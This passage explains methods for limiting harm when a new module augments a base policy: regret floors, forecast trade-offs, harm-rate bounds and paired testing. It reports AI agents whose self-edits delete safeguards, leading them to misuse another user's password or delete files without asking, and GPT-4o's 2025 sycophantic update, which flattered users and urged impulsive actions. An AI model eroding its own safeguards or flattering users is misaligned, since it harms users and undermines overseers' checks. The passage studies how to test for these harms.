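Both analyses assume that average rewards don't change. Suppose the base's average falls from 0.5 to 0.4 because demand drops, while the wrapper still calculates the floor from 0.5. Every round with the base now removes 0.05 from the budget. The budget never recovers, so the wrapper keeps blocking the module even if it would perform better than the base under the new conditions. Wu and colleagues have a version that estimates μ₀ during use, with about the same extra regret, but it also treats μ₀ as fixed. If the other rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round while the base's reward stays fixed, the extra regret from the floor in their analysis rises to the order of KL²/(αμ₀)². They don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

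### The price of a fixed allowance

A percentage floor is lenient in the long run because the permitted total loss grows with every round. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the permitted loss reaches 50,000 after a million rounds. An owner might prefer a fixed limit, such as a total loss of at most 10, however long the system runs.

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, showed that a fixed limit is very expensive. Take the largest regret that an algorithm can have to a given option, over all possible average rewards. If this worst-case regret is B for one of K options, then for some other option it is at least of order

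nK/B

With a million rounds and two options, a limit of B = 1,000 for the base allows a regret of about 2,000 to the module. A limit of 10 raises that regret to about 200,000. These figures leave out constant factors, but the regret to the module grows by exactly the same factor as the limit shrinks.

The learner can't discover a better module without trying it. Suppose the module is either 0.044 worse than the base per round or 0.044 better, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. If the module is worse, a regret limit of 10 permits only about 225 trials on average in a million rounds. The average of 225 rewards has a standard error of 0.067, and the two possible means differ by only 0.089, so the learner can't reliably tell which is correct.

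If the module is better, the learner starts with the same few trials and the same uncertainty. A standard inequality shows that the learner must choose the base in at least about a third of the rounds, which loses at least 14,800 units of reward. This is well below 200,000, but it is a proven lower bound with all constants included, and it is nearly 1,500 times the loss that the limit was meant to prevent.

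Lattimore also gives an algorithm that reaches the frontier up to a constant factor, so the theorem describes the real trade-off. The theorem is consistent with the result for percentage floors, because such a floor permits a total loss of B = αμ₀n, and n/B = 1/(αμ₀) is the same term as in the lower bound by Wu and colleagues.

### Learning while the base acts

In the bandit setting, a wrapper learns nothing about the module from a round in which it uses the base policy. It can learn more by showing people two outputs and asking which they prefer. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies this kind of feedback, which developers also use to fine-tune language models.

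The older safety check doesn't work with comparison feedback. The learner can infer only the difference in quality between two outputs, so it may never be able to prove that its total quality is above the floor. Deb and colleagues show that it can then fall short of the best option by a constant amount in every round. They instead define the floor by each output's probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences in quality.

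Falling back on the base also needs a change, because comparing the base's output with a copy of itself gives a random answer. The algorithm therefore pairs the base's output with the most informative of the promising alternatives. The floor adds a performance loss that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, although it can quadruple when α is halved.

This works because the floor counts only the better output of each pair. The person still sees the other output, which may be poor. That seems acceptable for two draft answers on a screen, but a patient can't receive two treatments and keep only the better result. In simulations, the algorithms always met the floor, while versions without the safety check fell below it in early rounds in nearly all settings.

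### When the learner sees what every option would have earned

Some systems reveal the outcome of every option in every round, not just the chosen one. For example, an investor who holds one stock can look up the returns of all the others. Theorists call this *full information*, and it removes most of the conflict between safety and learning. Even-Dar and colleagues showed in 2008 that a learner can keep its regret against a fixed base policy constant while its regret against the best option stays near the usual √n over n rounds.

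*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this with an algorithm called COMPASS-Hedge. It mixes the base with *Hedge*, a standard method that gives each option a weight that shrinks exponentially as the option's losses accumulate. At first the base has almost all the weight in the mixture. The algorithm doubles Hedge's share each time the base has fallen far enough behind, judging by the recorded losses.

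A simplified version shows why this is safe. Suppose Hedge never falls more than 8 units behind any single option. A mixture that gives Hedge a weight of 1/8 and the base the rest can then lose at most 1 unit to the base. The algorithm moves to the next phase only when some option is more than 16 units ahead of the base. Hedge is at most 8 units behind that option, so it must be more than 8 ahead of the base, and the mixture is more than 1 unit ahead of the base.

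| Weight on Hedge | Most the phase can lose to the base | Least the phase has gained when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | (last phase) |

Even if the last phase loses 8, the earlier phases have already gained 7, so the total loss is at most 1. If Hedge falls further behind than expected, the algorithm at least doubles its estimate of 8 and starts again with nearly all the weight on the base. The weights can stay small at first because Hedge learns equally fast at any weight. In the bandit setting, though, a weight of 1/8 would mean seeing the module's results in only about an eighth of the rounds.

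COMPASS-Hedge has three guarantees, for T rounds and A options:

| Regret to | Limit, up to constants | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| the base | log²T | none on how losses arise |
| the best option | √(T log A) · log²T | earlier choices have limited influence on later losses |
| the best option | log A · log²T/Δ | losses are independent with a fixed distribution, and one option is best by at least Δ |

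The algorithm doesn't need to know which conditions apply. Hu and colleagues describe the regret to the base as constant up to logarithmic factors. But after a million rounds, log²T is about 191, which with two options raises the middle limit from about 830 to about 159,000. They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid these factors.

They also tested the algorithm on daily returns of S&P 500 shares from 2015 to 2024. The benchmarks were a fund that tracks the index and NVIDIA, the best single share in hindsight. They report that the algorithm stayed close to the index fund throughout, while standard Hedge fell well behind, and that it had less regret relative to NVIDIA than Hedge did.

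### Running the module silently beside the base

Engineers can sometimes create full information by running the module on every live case, recording its output without using it, and scoring that output once the result is known. This is easy for a module that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, because engineers can compare both its forecast and the base policy's with actual demand. The trial carries no risk, and the learner can gather as much evidence as needed before the module first acts. Hu and colleagues mention asset returns and the known routing costs of an electricity grid as other examples.

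Running the module silently fails as a test when the outcome depends on the action. A bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. If the module would have approved the loan, a silent run records the disagreement but not which decision was right. In tasks with many steps, the silent module also encounters only the states that the base reaches, so its later proposals don't show where its own actions would have led.

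Even when every option has a visible result, the system's actions may change later results. A large fund, unlike a small investor, can't ignore its effect on prices. Hu and colleagues therefore limit how much the average loss in each round may depend on earlier choices. Over T rounds, these effects may add up to at most a constant times √T. With a constant of 1, that is 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round on average. If the environment can react without limit, no algorithm can guarantee that it will do well compared with what another policy would have earned if used from the start.

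The guarantee for the base needs no such condition, but it is weaker than it looks when actions have lasting effects. Suppose a shop lets a module set discounts, and customers learn to wait for them, so fewer buy at full price. The algorithm's regret compares its earnings with what full prices would earn from customers who already wait for discounts. That regret can be small even when the shop is much worse off than if it had never offered discounts.

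### Using a prediction that may be wrong

Sometimes the module supplies a forecast, and the wrapper must set how much weight to give it. The standard example is *ski rental*. Renting skis costs 1 per day and buying them costs b, and the skier doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, a good rule is to rent until the rent paid equals b and then buy. Skiers who follow this rule never pay more than twice what they would have paid knowing the season's length, and no deterministic rule can guarantee a lower ratio.

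When a forecast is available, researchers compare a strategy's cost with this ideal cost in two ways. *Consistency* is the worst ratio of the two costs when the forecast is exactly right, and *robustness* is the worst ratio when the forecast can be arbitrarily wrong. Always following the forecast gives perfect consistency but no robustness. With b = 100, a skier who expects a short season and keeps renting would pay 1,000 in a season of 1,000 days, while the ideal cost is 100.

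Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2018), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, proposed a compromise with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is for at least b days, the skier buys after λb days. Otherwise, the skier waits until day b/λ to buy. The consistency is 1 + λ and the robustness is 1 + 1/λ.

| λ | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
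| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

At λ = 1, the rule is the same as the base algorithm: the skier buys at time b whatever the forecast. At λ = 0.5 and b = 100, a skier who gets a forecast of a long season buys after 50 days. If the season is long, the skier pays 150 in total, compared with 100 for buying at the start. If the season ends just after the purchase, the skier has still paid 150, which is three times both the lowest possible cost and the cost under the base algorithm.

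Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, show that no deterministic rule can improve on this trade-off when b is large. Suppose the forecast is for a long season and the skier buys at time t. If the forecast is right, the cost is t + b and the ideal cost is b, so a consistency of 1 + λ requires t to be at most λb. But the season might instead end at t and, as with the bandits, the learner can't tell the two situations apart until it has committed itself. If the season does end at t, the ideal cost is only t, and the ratio is 1 + b/t, which is at least 1 + 1/λ.

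Choosing the purchase day at random improves average performance. Wei and Zhang prove that a randomized rule with a consistency of λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) can have a robustness of at best 1/(1 − e^(−λ)). At λ = 0.5, the consistency is about 1.27 and the robustness about 2.54. A deterministic rule with the same robustness has a consistency of 1.65. The randomized rule's figures are averages, so an unlucky draw can still cost more.

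Lu, Ren and Liu (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover*, find the same trade-off for a network that grows one point at a time, where every link needs a monitor on at least one end. They again reach bounds of 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ and prove both optimal for deterministic algorithms. They measure consistency against the cost of following the advice, however good or bad it is. At λ = 0.5, the owner therefore pays at most 1.5 times what the module alone would have cost and at most 3 times the ideal cost.

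### When a small error loses the whole gain

Forecasts are rarely exact, so an owner also needs to know how a small error affects the cost. In ski rental, the cost rises gradually with the error. Benomar and Perchet (2025) prove in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that at λ = 0.5, an error equal to 10% of the ideal cost raises the limit on cost from 1.5 to at most 1.65 times the ideal.

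Other optimal algorithms are *brittle*: an arbitrarily small error can take them to their worst case. One such algorithm searches for a target on a straight line without knowing its direction. The base method goes a short way in one direction, returns, then goes twice as far in the other, doubling the distance each time. It travels at most nine times the distance to the target. With a forecast of the target's position, the searcher can choose the turning points so that one falls exactly there. This lowers the ratio of distance travelled to target distance to 3 if the forecast is right and keeps it at most 9 if the forecast is wrong, so using the forecast appears to carry no risk.

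But suppose the target is 100 m away and the forecast is 99 m. The searcher turns back 1 m too early, goes 198 m in the wrong direction, and returns. It travels about 890 m instead of the 300 m needed with a perfect forecast, so a 1% error removes almost the entire gain.

Aiming a little past the forecast fixes most of this problem. Benomar and Perchet add a random extra distance, which averages 10% of the forecast in one setting. With a perfect forecast, the ratio rises from 3 to at most 3.2 on average. With a 1% error, it is at most 4.4, and it never exceeds 9.

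The fix can also weaken the worst-case guarantee. Suppose a seller sees prices between 1 and 100 one at a time and must accept or reject each before seeing the next. Without a forecast, accepting the first price of at least 10 guarantees a tenth of the highest price. One optimal way to use a forecast of the highest price guarantees half of it if the forecast is right and a fiftieth if it is wrong. When the forecast is 50 or more, the seller waits for a price of at least 50. If the highest price is 49.99, the seller rejects it and may have to accept 1.

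Benomar and Perchet lower the threshold by a random amount, so that the seller would almost always accept 49.99. In one setting, this reduces the guarantee for a perfect forecast from 50% of the highest price to 39% on average, and the worst-case guarantee from 2% to about 1.6%. For the related problem of selling a stock gradually, they cite a proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) that every algorithm with an optimal trade-off between these two kinds of guarantee is brittle.

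## Harm to individual cases and how to test for it

A performance floor limits a system's total loss, so the system can stay above the floor even when some cases end worse than they would have with the base policy. Counting those cases is harder than adding up rewards because it requires two results for each case, one from the system and one from the base policy.

### What two success rates reveal about harm

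Let Y₀ be the result of a case with the base alone and Y₁ its result with the module, where 1 is a success and 0 a failure. The harm rate is

h = P(Y₀ = 1 and Y₁ = 0)

Write p₀ and p₁ for the two success rates. These rates don't determine the number of losses, but they do limit it. The module can spoil a case only if the base succeeds in it, so h is at most p₀. Every spoiled case is also one of the module's failures, so h is at most 1 − p₁. And if the module succeeds less often than the base, harm must account for at least the difference. Together,

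max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Success rates of 70% and 80% are consistent with any harm rate from 0 to 20%, including the running example's 5%.

| Harm rate | Both succeed | Only the base succeeds | Only the module succeeds | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 5% (running example) | 65 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 14% | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 |
| 20% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

If each case has only one visible result, collecting more data doesn't help distinguish these rows. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) show in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* that, without further assumptions, even unlimited data can't tighten the upper limit. They then assume that the two results are not negatively correlated, which lowers the limit to p₀(1 − p₁), or 14% here. That assumption is often reasonable in medicine, since a patient in good general health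 tends to do well with either treatment. It is less safe for a module trained mainly on the base's failures, because such a module may be good at exactly the cases the base gets wrong and bad at the rest.

Sorting the cases into groups can narrow the range without that assumption. Suppose 70 of the 100 cases are easy and 30 are hard. The base succeeds in 65 easy cases and 5 hard ones, and the module succeeds in 62 easy cases and 18 hard ones. The formula then gives between 3 and 8 losses among the easy cases and between 0 and 5 among the hard ones, so the total harm rate is between 3% and 13%.

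### When both results are visible

Engineers can measure the harm rate directly if they can run the system with and without the module on the same stored input and score both outputs. Hou and Wang did this when they counted the exam answers that their news module changed from right to wrong. Engineers can also do this with a simulated robot by starting it twice from the same position, but they can't do it with a patient, because nobody can replay a treatment.

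Conversations are an intermediate case, because a stored conversation shows only how the user responded to the old version's replies. Once the new version replies differently, the rest of the record no longer shows what the user would have written.

Randomness can also look like harm. Suppose a language model answers every question correctly with a probability of 70%, and the module changes nothing. If engineers run each question once with the module and once without, the base will succeed and the module will fail in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the pairs. Engineers can measure this background rate by comparing two runs of the base. Repeating each question many times is more informative because it estimates the success rate on each question with and without the module, and a drop from 90% to 60% is a real loss.

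### Conformal policy learning

Jin and Egami's method limits the harm rate when nobody can observe an individual harm. It learns from a randomized trial in which each person receives either a treatment (the module) or the usual care (the base). Each result must be a success or a failure, one person's treatment must not affect another's result, and new people must come from the same population as those in the trial.

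For a trial that assigns the two options with equal probability, the version that aims for the highest success rate works as follows:

1. Use part of the records to train models that predict each person's chance of success with the treatment (μ₁) and without it (μ₀).
2. Rank people by the predicted benefit, μ₁ − μ₀, divided by the highest harm rate the predictions allow, min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁).
3. Go through the remaining records. If 1 − μ₁ is the smaller of those two numbers, keep the record only if the person received the treatment. Otherwise, keep it only if the person did not.
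4. Flag everyone among those kept who failed with the treatment or succeeded without it.
5. Treat a new person only if the predicted benefit is positive and (1 + number of flagged people who rank at least as high)/(1 + number of people kept) is at most α.

A person whom the treatment would harm fails with it and succeeds without it. Every such person gets a flag, whichever half of the trial they are in.

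Suppose step 3 keeps 199 people and α is 5%. The rule then allows treatment if at most 9 flagged people rank as high as the new person. If the treatment would harm the new person, at most 9 others it would harm rank as high, so the new person is among the ten highest-ranked people it would harm in the whole group of 200. Everyone in the group is equally likely to be the new person, so the chance that the new person is treated and harmed is at most 10/200, or 5%. The argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of the predictions, so the limit on harm holds even when bad predictions lower the benefit.

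Many flags are false, because a person who failed with the treatment might have failed without it too. In the running example, suppose the records contain nothing that distinguishes one case from another, and the method breaks ties at random. The module fails in 20% of cases, so a 5% limit lets it act in only about a quarter of all cases. The system then averages 72.5 successes, with a true harm rate of 1.25%. Leaving the module on everywhere would give 80 successes and a harm rate of exactly 5%, which is within the limit, but this can't be determined from the records.

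Good records reduce this drawback. If the wrapper can separate the easy cases from the hard ones, it can use the module on all 30 hard cases, where at most 5 losses are possible, and leave the easy ones to the base. With enough data, this gives 65 successes on the easy cases and 18 on the hard ones, for a total of 83, which is more than with the module always on.

### A trial with conspiracy beliefs

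Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024), in which people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to a GPT model. The model tried to talk the treated group out of the belief and had a neutral conversation with the control group. Success meant a belief score below 50 out of 100 afterwards. A person would be harmed if they kept the belief after the persuasive conversation but would have dropped it after the neutral one.

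They set the limit at 2.5% and tested the resulting policy on 667 participants. The harm column gives estimated upper bounds on the harm rates, so the true rates may be lower.

| Policy | People treated | Success rate | Estimated limit on harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Conformal policy learning | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |

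Leaving 62 people untreated reduced the treatment's gain of 17.4 percentage points by 2 points, or about 13 successes. It also lowered the limit on harm by about 10 people. The 13 successes are a net figure, so if the policy prevented 10 harms, it also withheld the treatment from about 23 people whom the treatment would have helped. These numbers are rough because the standard errors are around 1 percentage point for harm and 2 for success.

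The limit counts harms as a share of everyone, including people the policy leaves untreated. A policy that treats 100 of 1,000 people could therefore harm 50 of them and stay within a 5% limit. The harms could also fall mostly on one group. Jin and Egami suggest running the method separately for each group that needs protection, but each group then needs enough records of its own.

In simulations with a 10% limit on harm, the method stayed at the limit, while three alternatives exceeded it, including the earlier method by Li, Zheng and colleagues. Jin and Egami had made the two results negatively correlated, which breaks the earlier method's assumption. The comparison therefore shows what happens when that assumption is wrong, but not how often it is wrong.

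The exact guarantee also requires known treatment probabilities. In records from ordinary practice, these probabilities usually have to be estimated. The limit then holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if either those estimates or the predictions of success are accurate. In a simulation that Jin and Egami designed so that both were wrong, harm moderately exceeded a 5% limit.

### A penalty for harm in longer tasks

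*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Li and colleagues, covers tasks with many steps. It subtracts a penalty from the outcome at each step:

adjusted outcome = outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate here is the chance that the chosen action gives a worse outcome than a reference action would in the same state. A standard learning method then searches for the policy with the highest total adjusted outcome.

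To estimate a harm rate that nobody can observe, Li and colleagues assume a form for the relationship between the two outcomes. If both are normally distributed and the new action is better by d on average, then

harm rate = Φ(−d/σ), where σ² = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, and ρ is their correlation. The harm rate depends heavily on ρ, which can't be determined from the data. With d = 1 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the harm rate is 0 for ρ = 1, 16% for ρ = 0.5, 24% for ρ = 0 and 31% for ρ = −1. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

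The method was tested on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. The ranges cover ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Learned without a penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| β = 3 | 5.32–5.70 | 12.2–13.0% |
| β = 5 | 5.09–5.25 | 8.1–11.3% |
| β = 7 | 4.90–5.10 | 6.5–7.7% |

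The lightest penalty halved the harm rate and lowered the outcome by 6% to 12%. Heavier penalties produced smaller reductions. Li and colleagues did not try a negative ρ, which would give higher harm rates. They also report harm rates for the first two policies that do not change with ρ, although the formula depends on ρ, so it is unclear which value they used.

This test used one fixed drug combination as the reference action. The harm rates therefore don't measure how many patients would do worse than with their recorded treatment, which is the comparison an owner with a base policy needs. Li and colleagues define a version that compares with a base policy but do not test it on these data.

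Harm is also counted separately at each step, using only the immediate outcome. A treatment that makes a patient feel worse this month but much better next year therefore counts as harmful, while a treatment that makes the patient feel better this month but much worse next year does not.

Jin and Egami let the owner choose a limit on harm, whereas β only sets how heavily harm is penalized. Li and colleagues' theorem on harm bounds how far the learned policy's harm can differ from that of the best policy for the adjusted outcome. With a low β, that best policy may itself harm many people. Conformal policy learning therefore gives the stronger assurance for a single decision backed by a randomized trial, but it doesn't cover sequences of decisions.

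### How many runs it takes to find a rare harm

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies AI agents that rewrite their own instructions. An automatic test compares each edited version with the current one and keeps the edit if it passes. The current version corresponds to the base policy, and the edit to the add-on module.

In one environment tested by So and colleagues, the agent's notes sometimes contained another user's working password, and harm meant using it. Four written safeguards warned against this in different ways. The researchers ran the original and edited versions of the agent on the same tasks and measured *child-only harm*, the share of tasks in which only the edited version did harm. When an edit deleted a safeguard, this share was 1.6% if the remaining safeguards still kept the agent within the study's 5% threshold for harm, and 42.2% if they did not.

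If the true rate of new harm is h, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent pairs of runs is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With h = 1.6% and four pairs, that is about 6%. Catching a rate of 0.8% four times in five takes about 200 pairs.

| Rate of new harm | Pairs for an 80% chance of seeing one | Pairs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 59 |
| 0.8% | about 200 | about 370 |
| 0.1% | about 1,600 | about 3,000 |

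Without paired runs, a tester has to compare the overall harm rates of the two versions. Distinguishing a rate of 0.8% from one of 2.5% takes about 700 runs of each version, according to calculations by So and colleagues.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the harm rate when a test finds no harm. With n independent pairs of runs, the 95% limit is the h for which (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n. After 200 pairs without harm, the rate could still be 1.5%, or 15,000 harms in a million cases. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without harm, and a single harm among them would leave that unproven. This is still far fewer than the tens of thousands of cases it can take to certify a small average gain.

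The rule also requires the runs to be independent. In one set of experiments, the tests accepted 32 deletions after 114 runs on tasks with a trap, and none of those runs showed child-only harm. The rule would put the upper limit at 2.6%. But the runs covered only 48 distinct tasks, and if repeats of a task always end the same way, the limit is closer to 6%.

Testers need fewer runs if they choose dangerous cases. If one task in ten contains a trap, a harm rate of 0.8% on those tasks is 0.08% overall, so finding the harm would take about 200 pairs using only tasks with the trap, but about 2,000 using ordinary tasks. However, if a test on chosen cases finds no harm, the result is evidence only about the trap the testers had in mind.

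### Better tests of success can let more harm through

Testing average success on more tasks can increase harm. So and colleagues ran a second environment in which the agent cleaned up files, and one safeguard required it to ask the owner before deleting anything. They designed the environment so that this safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points. The test accepted an edit only if the gain in success was statistically significant. All six agents stayed within the harm threshold with 20 tasks per test, but all six ended above it with 40, because the larger test could detect the gain from removing the safeguard.

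A harm test result also applies only to the base model used in the test. In the password environment, one agent lost three safeguards through edits, even though it passed a harm check after each one. It misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with the original model and 57.5% with a weaker one, although two stronger models stayed at or below 5%. An owner who replaces the base model therefore has to repeat the harm test. So and colleagues also tried accepting an edit only if the agent stayed within the harm threshold whichever one of its remaining safeguards was removed. None of the six agents ended above the threshold, compared with five of six when the test measured only success.

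### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model try to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations gave generally favourable results, and so did an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users liked it.

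A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured approval through thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and people may well approve of a model that flatters them. The update also added a training reward based on thumbs-up ratings, so training and testing could both favor flattery. OpenAI thinks this reward weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, so testing the changes separately could miss a harm that appeared only in combination.

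OpenAI has not published a harm rate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so harm to one user in 10,000 would have meant 50,000 people. By the 3/n rule, ruling out that rate would require observing about 30,000 users and finding no harm, and someone would have to recognize any harm that occurred.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Having the earlier version available limited how long the harm lasted, but restoring it could not undo the effects of any advice that people had already followed.

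OpenAI has since said it will test models for sycophancy before release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

### Evidence for each promise

An owner who is told that a module "does no harm" can ask which of the four promises is meant, and then ask for evidence that the module keeps it.

| Promise | Evidence to ask for | Evidence that falls short |
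|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery | An argument from the code that the closed gate skips the module; bitwise comparisons under the batch sizes and hardware in actual use; an untouched copy of the base | Frozen weights, or equality before training |
| Inheritance of a property | A precise statement of the property; a check that this base meets the theorem's conditions; handovers from states the module really reaches | Tests of the base from its usual starting states |
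| Average return no worse than the base | A trial or certificate with its failure probability, permitted loss and number of candidates tested | A higher average in one run, or a certificate with a permitted loss larger than any possible gain |
| No individual case made worse | Counts of rescues and losses in paired runs, with an upper limit on the harm rate; where pairs are impossible, the range of possible harm rates and any assumption about correlation; a list of the harms tested | A higher success rate, or user approval |

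### What European law asks about stopping

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 4(e) concerns the ability to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education and credit assessment. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

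A robot can satisfy the stop provision by halting safely, without reproducing the base policy's output. Switching from the module to the base policy may not satisfy it, because the base policy keeps the robot moving. An owner may therefore need one switch that restores the base policy and another that stops the whole system.
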